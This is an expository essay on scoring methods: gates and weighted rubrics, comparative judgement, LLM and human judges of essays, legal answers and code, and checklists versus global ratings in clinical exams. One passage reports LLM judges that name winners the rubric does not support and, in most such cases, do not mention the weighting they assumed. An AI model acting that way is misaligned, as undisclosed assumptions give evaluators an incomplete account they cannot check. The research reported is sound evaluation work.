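A scoring mistake matters more at a gate than in a sum. In a sum of ten criteria, one mistaken score moves the total by a tenth, but a mistake at a gate decides the verdict. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of sound letters at each gate, and the mistakes are independent, one gate rejects 5% of sound letters and six gates reject 26%. Gates should therefore be few and limited to criteria that judges can score very accurately, such as whether a dose matches the prescription record. Whether the letter is "safe overall" is a poor gate because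 it lets a single holistic judgment reject the letter.

### Interactions between criteria

Zou and Xu object to weighted sums for creative work because the value of one feature sometimes depends on another. A weighted sum does ignore this, since it gives a vivid narrator the same credit in every story, but that doesn't mean it will rank stories badly.

The ellipses in Dawes's table are a useful test of adding scores, because their value depended entirely on interactions between features. The experimenters scored each ellipse on size, eccentricity and grayness, multiplied the scores in pairs and added the three products. A plain sum of the three scores still correlated at 0.97 with the true value, while the judgments of people who had received feedback after every trial correlated at 0.84. The sum worked well because increasing any feature always raised the value, and the other two features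 affected only the size of the increase.

A weighted sum of criterion scores fails when a feature helps in one setting and hurts in another. A slow opening may suit a ghost story and ruin a joke, so no single weight for pace can be right for both. A separate rubric for each kind of work can fix this if people know which kinds to separate. Similarly, separate weights for each forum helped to predict moderators' decisions in the study by Spangher and colleagues.

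The same researchers also tested directly for interactions among the criteria and, as reported earlier, found that models able to represent them did no better. This counts against the strong version of Zou and Xu's claim, at least for popularity with a crowd. The result isn't decisive, because noise in the scores makes interactions harder to detect. If two unrelated scores each have a reliability of 0.7, their product has a reliability of only about 0.5. The interactions that matter may also involve features nobody listed as criteria.

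Zou and Xu have tried a different rule themselves. Their test of creative writing, described by Zou and Xu (2026), in *QUIET*, gives a model a story with blanks to fill, where each answer limits what can sensibly come later. The score for each blank is

$$\text{satisfaction} \times (1 + \text{surprise})$$

An answer that breaks the story's constraints gets zero however surprising it is, and a correct but predictable answer gets a modest score. The rule therefore includes both a gate and an interaction, but it still sums the scores for the blanks across the story. Zou and Xu compared 12 models under 14 versions of the aggregation formula, and every version put Google's Gemini models at the top and GPT-3.5 last. The LLM judges were a bigger problem than the formula, because their scores agreed poorly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.27) and a coarser scale did not help.

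Modeling interactions between criteria can be worth the effort when specialists already know how the criteria interact. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* compared two versions of a program that helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. One version wrongly treated every observation as independent evidence, so it would count two signs of the same underlying change twice. The other represented the links between observations, and the evaluation found the extra work worthwhile. Specialists in fiction have no comparable knowledge of how their criteria interact, so a developer would have to learn the interactions from noisy scores.

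### When nobody has set the weights

Many rubrics list criteria but give no rule for resolving conflicts between them. The conclusion can then depend on whatever trade-offs the scale's designer or the judge happens to make.

Medical researchers have seen this with scales for grading clinical trials. In *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis*, Jüni, Witschi and colleagues (1999) applied 25 published quality scales to the same 17 trials, which compared a newer form of the blood thinner heparin with the standard form for preventing clots after surgery. With six of the scales, the high-quality trials showed no difference between the drugs, and only the low-quality trials favored the newer one. With seven others, only the high-quality trials favored the newer drug. With the remaining 12, high- and low-quality trials gave similar results.

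Each scale looked reasonable, but the scales contained different items and weighted them differently. The total scores had no reliable relationship with the trials' results, but one item did. Trials reported larger benefits when the people assessing the outcomes knew which drug each patient had received. The totals hid this effect by combining that item with others that didn't matter here. Jüni and colleagues recommend examining the relevant features one at a time instead of adding them up, which supports using explicit criteria without an overall score.

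When a rubric doesn't give weights for its criteria, LLM judges can fill them in without reporting it. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, November 2026) calls this *silent value completion*. In one example, someone asks how to get to campus. Response A gives two travel options and mentions the cost, while Response B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four criteria, and each response meets a different two. If the criteria that A meets have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, B wins by the same margin. The rubric permits either verdict because it doesn't specify the weights.

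Their test for whether a rubric supports a winner is simple to state. Let $x_i$ be A's score minus B's on criterion $i$. The rubric supports A only if

$$\sum_i w_i x_i > 0 \quad \text{for every set of weights the rubric allows}$$

If some weights the rubric allows favor A and others favor B, the judge should report that the rubric doesn't determine which is better, or state the extra assumption behind its choice.

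Pan and colleagues first gave six open-weight models the exact result for each criterion, so that the models couldn't misread a response. They instructed the models to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and not to decide by majority. All six models handled every clear case correctly. But when the criteria conflicted, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 pairs.

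About three quarters of those verdicts changed when the two responses swapped places, so they partly reflected the order of presentation. The 577 that stayed the same all went to the response that won on more criteria. This rule weights every criterion equally, which may be a sensible default, but the people who wrote the rubric had prohibited it in the instructions.

Models that reason before answering followed the rule much better, and three of them made only 2 unsupported choices in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol judged 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, this time from the responses themselves. When the instructions stated the rule, it never named an unsupported winner. When they left the trade-off open, it did so 44% of the time, and in about two thirds of those cases it didn't mention the assumption it had made.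 The two sets of instructions also asked for different output formats, which may explain some of the difference.

Even with the rule set, people may not accept the verdict, because the scores may be wrong. In a set of real AI responses, Pan and colleagues found 23 pairs where four human raters all saw the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. GPT-6.1-sol had the rule in its instructions but still named a winner in 16 of 45 judgments. In those 16, it applied the rule correctly to its own scores, but those scores showed no conflict.

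Differences in scoring also matter a great deal among people. Pan and colleagues applied the same rule to human criterion scores and compared the result with one rater's overall choice. Across 2,707 comparisons, the rule contradicted that choice 0.6% of the time when it used the rater's own scores and 28.8% of the time when it used the average scores of the other three raters. The first figure may be so low partly because of a halo effect, since raters who already prefer one response can easily score it higher on every criterion. The comparisons include only cases where the rule could name a winner from either set of scores, so they leave out the hardest conflicts.

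In a larger collection, where people had compared AI models on four criteria, 78% of comparisons had one model that was at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. Choosing that model contradicted the person's overall preference 0.9% of the time. To settle more cases, Pan and colleagues allowed each criterion any weight between 0.2 and 0.4, which gives the win to a model that is ahead on three criteria and behind on one. The extra verdicts contradicted people's overall preferences 3.9% of the time, so a declared majority rule predicted those preferences fairly well.

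They also tried a version that allowed the trust, ethics and safety criterion to carry more weight. It gave no verdict when a model was ahead on the other three criteria but behind on that one, which left 238 comparisons for someone to review.

Developers might prefer to infer the weights from a person's choices. Pan and colleagues did this for 80 raters. They took up to four of each rater's earlier choices between responses with conflicting strengths, and kept only the weights that fitted those choices. This settled 110 more comparisons, but the new verdicts contradicted the rater's preference in 16 of the 106 cases where the rater had one.

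## Comparing whole pieces of work

A GP can choose the better of two discharge letters without scoring either, so nobody has to agree on criteria or weights first. *Comparative judgement* builds a ranking from many such choices. Its supporters argue that people compare more reliably than they score, and that a choice can reflect qualities that no rubric lists. Comparison has outperformed rubrics in several studies, but some of its advantage comes from pooling many judges, and some may come from a preference for longer work.

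### From choices to a scale

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone argued that people are better at comparing two things than at giving each one an absolute value. In his model, an essay's apparent quality varies a little each time someone reads it, so the better of two essays usually wins, but not always. How often it wins shows how far apart the two are. The claim that people are better at comparing has less evidence than its popularity suggests. According to *Comparative Judgement*, an overview from the English exam board AQA, critics complain that the claim's advocates usually cite only Thurstone and one other experimental psychologist, Donald Laming.

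Researchers now often use a simpler formula, the *Bradley–Terry model*. If essays A and B have qualities $a$ and $b$, then

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

Two equally good essays each win half the time. If one essay is a point better than the other, it wins with probability 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. With a two-point lead, it wins 88% of the time.

A program builds a scale by using the formula in reverse, to calculate scores from choices. Suppose teachers prefer A to B in 8 choices out of 10, and B to C in 7 out of 10. The odds of A beating B are 4 to 1, and the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. The same method gives a gap of 0.85 between B and C. A therefore scores about 2.2 points higher than C and should beat it about 90% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. Real choices are rarely this consistent, so the program looks for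 the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

These indirect comparisons keep the work manageable. A thousand essays form 499,500 possible pairs, but if each essay appears in ten comparisons, the judges make only 5,000 choices.

Rubric designers argue about how much weight to give criteria such as clarity and completeness. Judges who compare whole pieces of work still weigh these criteria against each other, but each judge does so privately, and the final scale combines all of their weightings.

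### Reliability and cost in schools

Much of the early enthusiasm came from *adaptive* comparative judgement, which uses the results so far to decide which pairs to show next. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt) describes a system that shows judges pairs of students' work in a web browser. In 2012 Alastair Pollitt argued that the method was far more reliable than marking. Its supporters typically reported reliabilities above 0.93, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for conventional mark schemes.

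Adaptive pairing inflates those figures. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, a simulation study by Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, reports that the usual reliability statistic can exceed 0.8 even when the data are random. This can happen because some essays win their first few comparisons by luck, and the program then pairs lucky winners with one another and lucky losers with one another. Few later comparisons set a winner against a loser, so little corrects the early luck, and the two groups appear far apart.

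Without adaptive pairing, reliability depends heavily on how many comparisons each essay gets, as a 2019 meta-analysis by San Verhavert and colleagues also found. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, measured the effort those comparisons take. They had 15 experienced examiners judge English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. The examiners compared one set of 150 essays in random pairs. They marked another set with a simplified mark scheme, giving only a broad level on each of the two official criteria. The researchers then checked how well each method's results correlated with the same pupils' marks on a similar essay in another exam.

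| Method | Judgments per essay | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay | Hours per 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mark scheme | 1 | 0.50 to 0.73 (from earlier research) | 0.60 to 0.64 | 149 |
| Simplified mark scheme | 1 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 52 |
| Simplified mark scheme | 3 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 157 |
| Comparison | 4 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 122 |
| Comparison | 10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 304 |
| Comparison | about 19 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 568 |

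A single comparison took 3.65 minutes, while marking one essay with the full scheme took 8.92 minutes. But each essay needed about ten comparisons to reach good reliability, so comparing took twice as long overall as marking. Three examiners using two broad criteria did as well as ten comparisons in about half the time. On this evidence, pooling several opinions matters more than whether examiners compare or score.

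The study has some limits. It used a different set of essays for each method and calculated reliability with different formulas, and the differences in correlation among the pooled methods were not statistically significant. The hours also exclude training, and comparison may need less of it.

Pooling may also explain part of a result that Tes, an education magazine, reports from nine English schools. A panel of teachers and a senior moderator assessed writing by 349 pupils aged 10 and 11. A teacher using the official rubric gave the same grade as the moderator 70% of the time, compared with 88% for comparative judgement. The comparative scale combines many choices, while the 70% is for teachers grading alone.

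### AI judges of pupils' writing

LLM judges make repeated comparisons cheap. No More Marking, a company that sells comparative judgement to schools, first asked a model to mark each piece of writing separately, but the model made "baffling errors" and often disagreed with teachers. The model did better when it compared pieces. The company's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils in 177 British secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 choices between pairs, and the AI judges agreed with 83% of them. Its *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that nearly half a million pieces have been assessed since early 2025.

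Daisy Christodoulou and Chris Wheadon, the company's director of education and chief executive, report in *The black box of AI assessment* that two people judging creative writing agree about 85% of the time, so the AI judges come close to the human rate. Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements after each assessment and finds that most come from people pressing the wrong button or struggling with bad handwriting. A review by an independent person who didn't know which choice was the machine's would be more convincing.

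Agreement rates also depend on how much the paired pieces differ in quality. By the Bradley–Terry formula, two independent judges should agree 61% of the time on essays one point apart and 79% on essays two points apart. A rate of 83% could mean that the AI judges are good, or just that many of the pairs were easy.

No More Marking's *How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)* reports that, in a history assessment on the Battle of Hastings, the company's judges gave higher scores on average to essays with more false statements. One of the best essays had the wrong month for the battle in its first sentence, while one of the worst had no factual errors but was very short. The company attributes this to ambitious pupils writing more and so making more mistakes. It advises against prescriptive criteria for long writing, because pupils who lose marks for every error will write less. Its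 explanation is reasonable for those two essays, but across the whole assessment, fluent prose could also have distracted the judges from the errors.

*Principles of AI use in marking* notes that, for official exams in England, using AI alone to decide a student's mark breaks the rules of Ofqual, the exam regulator. No More Marking recommends that teachers make 10% of the judgments.

### Lawyers compare and score the same tasks

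In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, experts from many occupations compare pieces of professional work without knowing which came from a model. This design assumes that comparison works at least as well as scoring. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 51 lawyers, who had a median of 10 years' experience.

The researchers took 30 tasks from a private benchmark built by the legal AI company Harvey. One task was to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favor, and another was to list every harm alleged in a deposition. Legal experts had already written a separate rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task.

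The researchers set the quality of each answer in advance so that neither evaluation method would define it. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate), with six qualities all set to the same level in each answer: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. They made 50 versions of each answer and kept the differences between levels fairly subtle so that choosing wouldn't be trivial. In an earlier check, GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one 69 times out of 100.

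Each lawyer alternated between the two methods. On one task they used the rubric to score an answer from each level, and on the next they chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

Comparison recovered the intended order much better than rubric scoring did. Yang and colleagues pooled the judgments on each task, ranked the three levels, and correlated that ranking with the intended one. The average correlation was 0.908 for comparison and 0.150 for rubrics. The win rate, which is how often individual judgments put the answer from the higher level first (counting a tied rubric score as half), was 0.669 for comparison and 0.542 for rubrics. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

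The first contrast looks far larger than the second, although both describe the same judgments. One reason is that a ranking of three levels without ties can produce only four correlations, so a small error changes the result a lot. The correlation is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighboring levels are swapped, −0.5 if the top level is moved to the bottom or the bottom level to the top, and −1 if the order is reversed.

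Pooling judgments widens the gap much more. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task. The majority of 17 independent judges would be right about 93% of the time if each judge were right 66.9% of the time, but only about 64% of the time if each were right 54.2% of the time. In the study, pooled comparisons put 91% of the pairs of levels in the intended order, while pooled rubric scores did so for 57%, which chance could explain.

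Adding lawyers would bring comparison closer to perfect if each lawyer favors the higher level even slightly more often than not. It would not help a rubric that measures something other than the six qualities, because the average score would converge on the wrong order. The correlations are therefore more useful to a developer who can pool many lawyers' judgments. A law firm that wants one partner's opinion of two drafts would learn more from the win rates, where comparison leads by 13 percentage points.

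### Doubts about the legal result

The intended levels are a questionable standard because the answers meant to be better were almost always longer. Choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did.

Yang and colleagues tested whether length affected the lawyers' preferences by regenerating the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% with the original pairs. If being longer helped the excellent answers as much as being shorter hurt them, length accounts for about 66% of the original preference above the 50% expected by chance, and the excellent answers would win only 57% of the time at equal length.

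Some of that preference may be justified, because a longer legal analysis can cover more risks, and lengthening the weaker answers may have improved them. But if most of it is bias, comparison's advantage over rubrics could be much smaller than it looks. The study didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the altered answers, so we can't tell from it how much of the preference is bias.

The most experienced lawyers, with at least 20 years in practice, matched the intended order in 56% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years matched it in 74%. This is another reason to doubt that comparison works by drawing on tacit knowledge, since the senior lawyers should then have done better. They may have been less impressed by length or disagreed about which answers were excellent.

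Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, raises two further objections. The first is that the levels changed all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. The second is that nobody had checked the rubrics against answers that people had already graded, so the rubrics may have been poor.

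Yang and colleagues partly answer the first objection. They generated answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others, and GPT-5.4 still did better when it compared whole answers than when it used the rubrics (a win rate of 0.58 against 0.45), though no lawyers judged those answers.

The rubric results partly support the second objection. About three quarters of the time, two answers from different levels got the same score on a criterion. The rubric could record that both answers mentioned a filing deadline, but not that one explained it better. GPT-5.4's penalties were also a problem. Its average positive points rose from 9.4 at the lowest level to 9.9 at the middle and 10.3 at the highest, but its average deductions rose from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the totals barely changed. As with the Hastings essays, the more ambitious answers apparently gave the judge more to penalize.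 When the researchers dropped the deductions, GPT-5.4's pooled scores put the excellent level above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Dropping them made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

### Comparing one criterion at a time

When the lawyers compared answers instead of scoring them with a rubric, they saw two answers together and judged each as a whole. Either difference could explain the result. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) separates them by having an LLM judge compare two answers on each criterion.

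The test used 3,785 pairs of computer programs, such as games and web pages. For each pair, people had recorded which program they preferred or marked a tie. The judge, a mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, predicted the human verdict. The table shows how often it was right.

| | Each program judged separately | Both programs judged together |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic judgment | not tested | 60.4% |
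| Criteria | 55.0% at best | 61.8% |

Using criteria worked worse than holistic judgment when the judge scored each program separately, and slightly better when the judge compared the two programs on every criterion. On a second collection, limited to web development, a more refined version of the pairwise method was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.0% for holistic judgment and 61.1% for separate scoring.

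Separate scoring probably did badly because the judge could only answer yes or no on each criterion. If both programs draw the chart the user asked for, both pass, and the judge can't record that one chart is easier to read. The lawyers' rubrics lost information in the same way. The method of combining the results doesn't explain the gap, because separate scoring did no better when an LLM combined them than when a formula did.

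The complete method that Li and colleagues propose reached 66.3%, using both the criteria and written guidance about what people tend to prefer, which a model wrote from a separate set of human choices. The holistic judge reached 64.4% with the same guidance, so the criteria added between one and two percentage points. Comparing the programs on each criterion, instead of scoring them separately, added nearly seven.

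The standard favors comparison, since the people whose verdicts the judge had to predict had also compared the programs. Still, these results show that a developer can get the benefits of comparison without giving up criteria. Nagl also cites a study of American law exams in which a judge that compared answers using the rubric did as well as one that scored them.

The order of presentation affected the verdicts, as it did in the tests by Pan and colleagues. On individual criteria, the judge chose the first program 44.4% of the time and the second 31.5%. Li and colleagues repeated every comparison with the programs in the opposite order and discarded the verdicts that changed. This evened out how often the judge chose each position and raised accuracy by one percentage point, but it required judging every criterion twice.

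### What a ranking leaves out

A comparative scale has no natural zero, so it can't show on its own where a pass begins. Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, adding five points to every essay's score doesn't change its predictions. If two discharge letters both give the wrong dose of a blood thinner, one still wins the comparison, and a thousand such letters could be ranked even though none was safe to send.

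No More Marking ran into this problem with practice exams. On a question worth 40 marks, its method gave the best pupil in the group 40, whether or not the answer deserved it. *Solving GCSE mocks with Comparative Judgement* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) describes the company's solution, in which teachers mark a sample of the answers with the official mark scheme and a program adjusts the comparative scale to fit those marks. The company still regards comparison as more accurate, but it needed criteria to turn the ranking into marks.

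A standard can also come from work that people have already graded. AQA used comparisons to check that the grade boundaries in two GCSE English exams were equally demanding. GDPval includes work by human professionals, so a model's wins against that work show how the model compares with them. In both cases, someone has to decide separately whether the reference work is good enough.

A choice between two pieces, with no reasons given, offers the writer no feedback because it doesn't record what the losing piece lacked. It also gives an auditor very little to check. Walland and Benton told their examiners that "gut reaction/instinct is fine" and that they didn't need to explain their decisions. That saves time, but a pupil who appeals would learn only that several examiners preferred other essays. Nagl points out that German law entitles exam candidates to the essential reasons for their grade,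 and that a preference alone can't supply them.

Asking judges to give reasons would fill part of this gap, but it would take longer and could change their judgments, as it did with the strawberry jams. Nagl suggests comparing each answer with a fixed reference answer and recording a reason for every criterion, but found no study that tested this on legal work.

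## Grading skilled performance in clinical examinations

When a student examines a patient, someone usually has to grade the performance while watching it. Medical schools have long had examiners mark items on a checklist or give a *global rating*, which is a holistic judgment on a scale, and they often use both for the same performance. These exams are the closest thing to a long-running direct test of the two methods. Global ratings have usually been at least as reliable as checklists, and in some studies they reflected expertise that checklist scores did not. Checklists have done better where a task has fixed steps.

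### How the exams work

In an *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE), students move through a series of timed stations and perform a clinical task at each one. A student might question an actor playing a patient with a cough at one station and stitch a wound on a model at another. An examiner at each station has a checklist of what the student should do. Newble (2004), in *Techniques for measuring clinical competence*, presents the format as a partial answer to serious weaknesses in the reliability and validity of traditional clinical exams.

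Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, describe two such exams at a Saudi medical college. In both, 93 students spent six minutes at each of ten stations. The examiner marked a checklist during the performance, then gave a global rating from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent).

A student who does well at one station may do badly at the next, which calls for different knowledge. If the scores at any two stations correlate at $r$, the average over $k$ stations has a reliability of

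$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

When scores on different stations correlate at 0.2, eight stations give a reliability of 0.67 and sixteen give 0.80. Newble therefore stresses the need for long exams. Researchers who compare checklists with global ratings look closely at how consistent each is from station to station.

### Checklists and growing expertise

In *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales* (1998), Regehr, MacRae and colleagues tested both formats on 53 surgical residents, who are qualified doctors training as surgeons. Each resident performed eight simulated procedures while two surgeons watched. One surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating.

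Reliability across stations was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for global ratings that followed a checklist, and 0.85 for global ratings alone. The global ratings also predicted the residents' level of training better. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in training level, and adding the global ratings raised this to 71%. Results were very similar for predicting separate evaluations of the finished operations. However, surgeons who knew which residents were senior could have rated them more generously, which is harder to do with a checklist.

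Filling in a checklist first neither improved nor worsened the surgeons' overall judgment, whereas listing reasons had worsened the judgment of the students who tasted strawberry jams.

The best-known evidence against checklists came a year later from *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), which compared medical students on clinical placements, family practice residents and experienced family physicians. The experienced physicians got higher global ratings but lower checklist scores than the other two groups, according to Mahmoud (2023), in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings*.

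The usual explanation is that experts skip questions. A beginner who can't yet tell which questions matter has to ask them all, while an experienced doctor can reach the diagnosis with fewer questions. On a list of 20 questions, a student who asks 18 would score 90%, and a doctor who reaches the right diagnosis after 10 would score 50%.

Beginners can also earn points without understanding why a question matters. In *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, Chumley (2008) imagines two students with a patient who has a headache. One asks about nausea and changes in vision because something the patient said suggests migraine. The other asks the same questions of every patient, whatever the complaint. Both get the points, although a doctor watching them could see that only one is reasoning about headaches. Chumley adds that checklist writers keep only the items they all agree on. Many of these,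 such as asking when the symptoms started, require no specialized knowledge.

There is less direct evidence for this explanation. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, recorded 14 students, 14 residents and 14 family physicians interviewing actors, and classified everything they said. Questions made up 76% of the students' remarks and 67% of the physicians'. But the differences between the groups were subtle, and only their use of summary statements differed significantly.

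Exam technique could also explain part of the result. Mahmoud describes an experiment by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist asked many closed questions and did better on the checklist, while students who expected global ratings asked more open questions and did better on the ratings. Experienced physicians may have scored badly on checklists partly because they had no recent practice at performing for one.

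Wood and Pugh (2019) challenge the idea that checklists miss expertise, which they say rests mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They examined internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years at 27 stations. Only one station had global ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally.

So the failure that Hodges and colleagues found is not typical of OSCE stations, though it may still be real for very experienced doctors. Residents may improve for years by learning to ask the right questions, and only later learn which ones they can skip.

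### Choosing and weighting the items

Part of the problem is which items a checklist includes. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, started with six cases that had checklists of about 20 items each. Four clinicians picked the items that helped distinguish between the possible diagnoses. The researchers then scored 155 medical students with both the full and shortened lists.

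Items on the shorter lists were better at separating strong students from weak ones (0.42 against 0.28 on a standard index). The actors also filled in the shorter lists more accurately. But a broader measure of reliability rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. The study included no experienced doctors, so it can't show whether a shorter list would stop experts from losing points.

Checklist items don't have to be yes-or-no or carry equal weight. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) describes newer checklists that combine related steps into a single item and allow partial credit. A student might get full credit for measuring blood pressure to within 5% and partial credit for measuring it to within 10%.

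Homer and colleagues rescored a final-year exam at a British medical school without the weights its designers had chosen. This changed whether 8 students (3%) had to take a second round of stations. The researchers estimated that these 8 made up about 30% of the students near the pass mark. The weights mattered mainly in close cases, as they do when someone chooses between two finalists.

### Reliability and reuse across tasks

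*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) combined 45 studies of simulated procedures, with 1,819 trainees. The table gives the average reliabilities.

| Kind of reliability | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consistency across stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Consistency across items | 0.66 | 0.92 |

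Examiners agreed about equally well whether they used checklists or global ratings, but global ratings were more consistent from station to station. The figures for consistency across items are less informative because the checklist figure comes from only four studies and is very uncertain, and a halo effect could inflate the figure for global ratings. In most studies, the two formats distinguished between levels of training about equally well. When they differed, global ratings usually did better.

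A global rating scale is also easier to reuse than a checklist. A checklist for stitching a wound can't be used for resuscitation, so every task needs its own list, and someone has to test each one. But 27 of the 45 studies used or adapted the same global scale, which researchers had developed for technical skills. Reuse may explain some of the consistency across stations, because examiners grow familiar with a scale they see repeatedly.

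Fewer than half of the studies described training examiners to use the scale, yet agreement was high for both formats, possibly because researchers often chose trainees at very different stages, whose performances are easy to tell apart. Scores on the two formats correlated at 0.76, but in 39 of the studies the same examiner filled in both, so one score could have influenced the other.

Many of these "global" scales are closer to short rubrics than to a single overall rating. The global scales had six items on average, compared with 19 for the checklists. The review therefore mostly compares a few broad, graded criteria with many narrow yes-or-no ones.

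*The risks of thoroughness* (Cunnington, Neville and Norman, 1996) compared detailed checklists with a single global rating per station. Examiners graded 39 students with the checklists and another 57 with only the global rating. Both formats were equally reliable and correlated similarly with a multiple-choice test.

A checklist did worse than an overall rating in a Dutch study of emergency care. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) tested 144 residents, who each handled one simulated emergency. An examiner used a checklist to judge whether the resident made each critical decision correctly and on time, then rated overall performance from 1 to 10. The overall rating correlated 0.27 with a knowledge test, while the checklist's correlation of 0.14 was not statistically significant.

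Eight examiners then rescored recordings of 22 residents. They agreed more on the overall rating (0.50) than on whether the listed decisions were correct (0.30). The examiners came from different specialties and said they disagreed about which items were relevant.

Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that checklists in general should give way to more global scales, but their results don't support such a broad conclusion. With about 140 residents, the difference between correlations of 0.27 and 0.14 could easily be due to chance. Average checklist scores also ranged from 92% to 96% in three of the four emergencies but were only 40% in the other, while overall ratings barely changed. A resident's checklist score therefore depended heavily on the case, which would hide much of any link between that score and knowledge.

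A well-designed checklist can reliably grade performance in simulated emergencies. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments* reports a reliability above 0.9 for both formats when examiners scored simulated pediatric emergencies. Scores on both rose slightly with training. The paper stresses careful design, testing and examiner training.

### Feedback, new examiners and bias

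A checklist can show a student that they forgot to check the patient's pulse, while an overall score of 3 out of 5 leaves them not knowing what to practice. Ilgen and colleagues also suggest that a checklist helps examiners who don't know the task well and may reduce the training they need, though they say this needs more research.

Two later experiments give reason to doubt that new examiners grade more reliably with detailed lists. In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015), six experienced examiners and six newcomers scored videos of 12 students performing four tasks, such as putting a halter on a cow. With checklists, reliability was 0.76 for the experienced examiners and 0.42 for the newcomers. With a global scale, it was 0.86 and 0.70. But everyone completed the checklist before the global scale, so the newcomers may have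 learned from it what to look for.

*Abdominal ultrasound performance assessment* (Schneider, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by putting two assessors at each station. One used a scale with detailed descriptions for that task, and the other used a generic scale covering the same five areas. Most of the assessors were tutors only slightly ahead of the 80 students they graded, and all had practiced on example videos. The generic scale was still more reliable. An exam would need ten stations to reach the usual standard of reliability with the generic scale, and 13 with the detailed one. Both scales used graded scores, so the study tested the effect of detail, not of yes-or-no items. Schneider and colleagues still consider the detailed scale useful for feedback.

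Global ratings leave more room for bias than checklists do. Read and colleagues mention examiners' preferences for a particular technique and their reactions to a student's age, appearance or gender. But checklists don't remove these effects. In *Examiner effect on the objective structured clinical exam*, five medical schools used identical checklists for knee and shoulder examinations. Each school's examiners still gave higher marks for knowledge and skill than a reference examiner who watched the same students. Male examiners also gave higher scores to female students.

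The risk seems to depend on what the examiner is judging. Chong, Taylor and colleagues (2018), in *Examiner seniority and experience are associated with bias when scoring communication*, found that examiners' backgrounds in Australian exams were linked to the scores they gave for communication, but not for physical examination. An examiner can see whether a student tested a reflex, but has to decide what counts as good communication.

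### Fixed procedures and open consultations

Chumley wants schools to abandon or rethink checklists for consultations, but considers them ideal for tasks that follow the same steps every time, such as starting an intravenous line. Heart ultrasound is a more demanding example. Guidelines specify which images a doctor should record, but getting good ones takes skill.

In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika, 2013), 45 doctors scanned the same healthy man. An expert scored the images without knowing who had made them. Checklist scores and global ratings tracked the doctors' level of expertise almost equally well (0.74 and 0.76). When another expert rescored ten of the scans, the two experts agreed far more closely on the checklist totals (0.95) than on the global ratings (0.61).

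Experience didn't lower checklist scores in this study, because a consultant who knows the heart well still has to record every required view. The checklist also graded features of each image from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing image. Unlike a list of yes-or-no items, it could reflect how well a doctor had done each step.

In ordinary exams, the difference between procedures and consultations is less clear. Khan and Khan calculated how much of the variation in one kind of score the other explained. In their second exam, the share was 80% for managing a patient's treatment, 53% for procedures and 43% for taking a medical history. In the first exam, history taking (66%) was about level with procedures (68%), and one history station reached 85%. The wording of the list and the choice of case may matter as much as the type of task.

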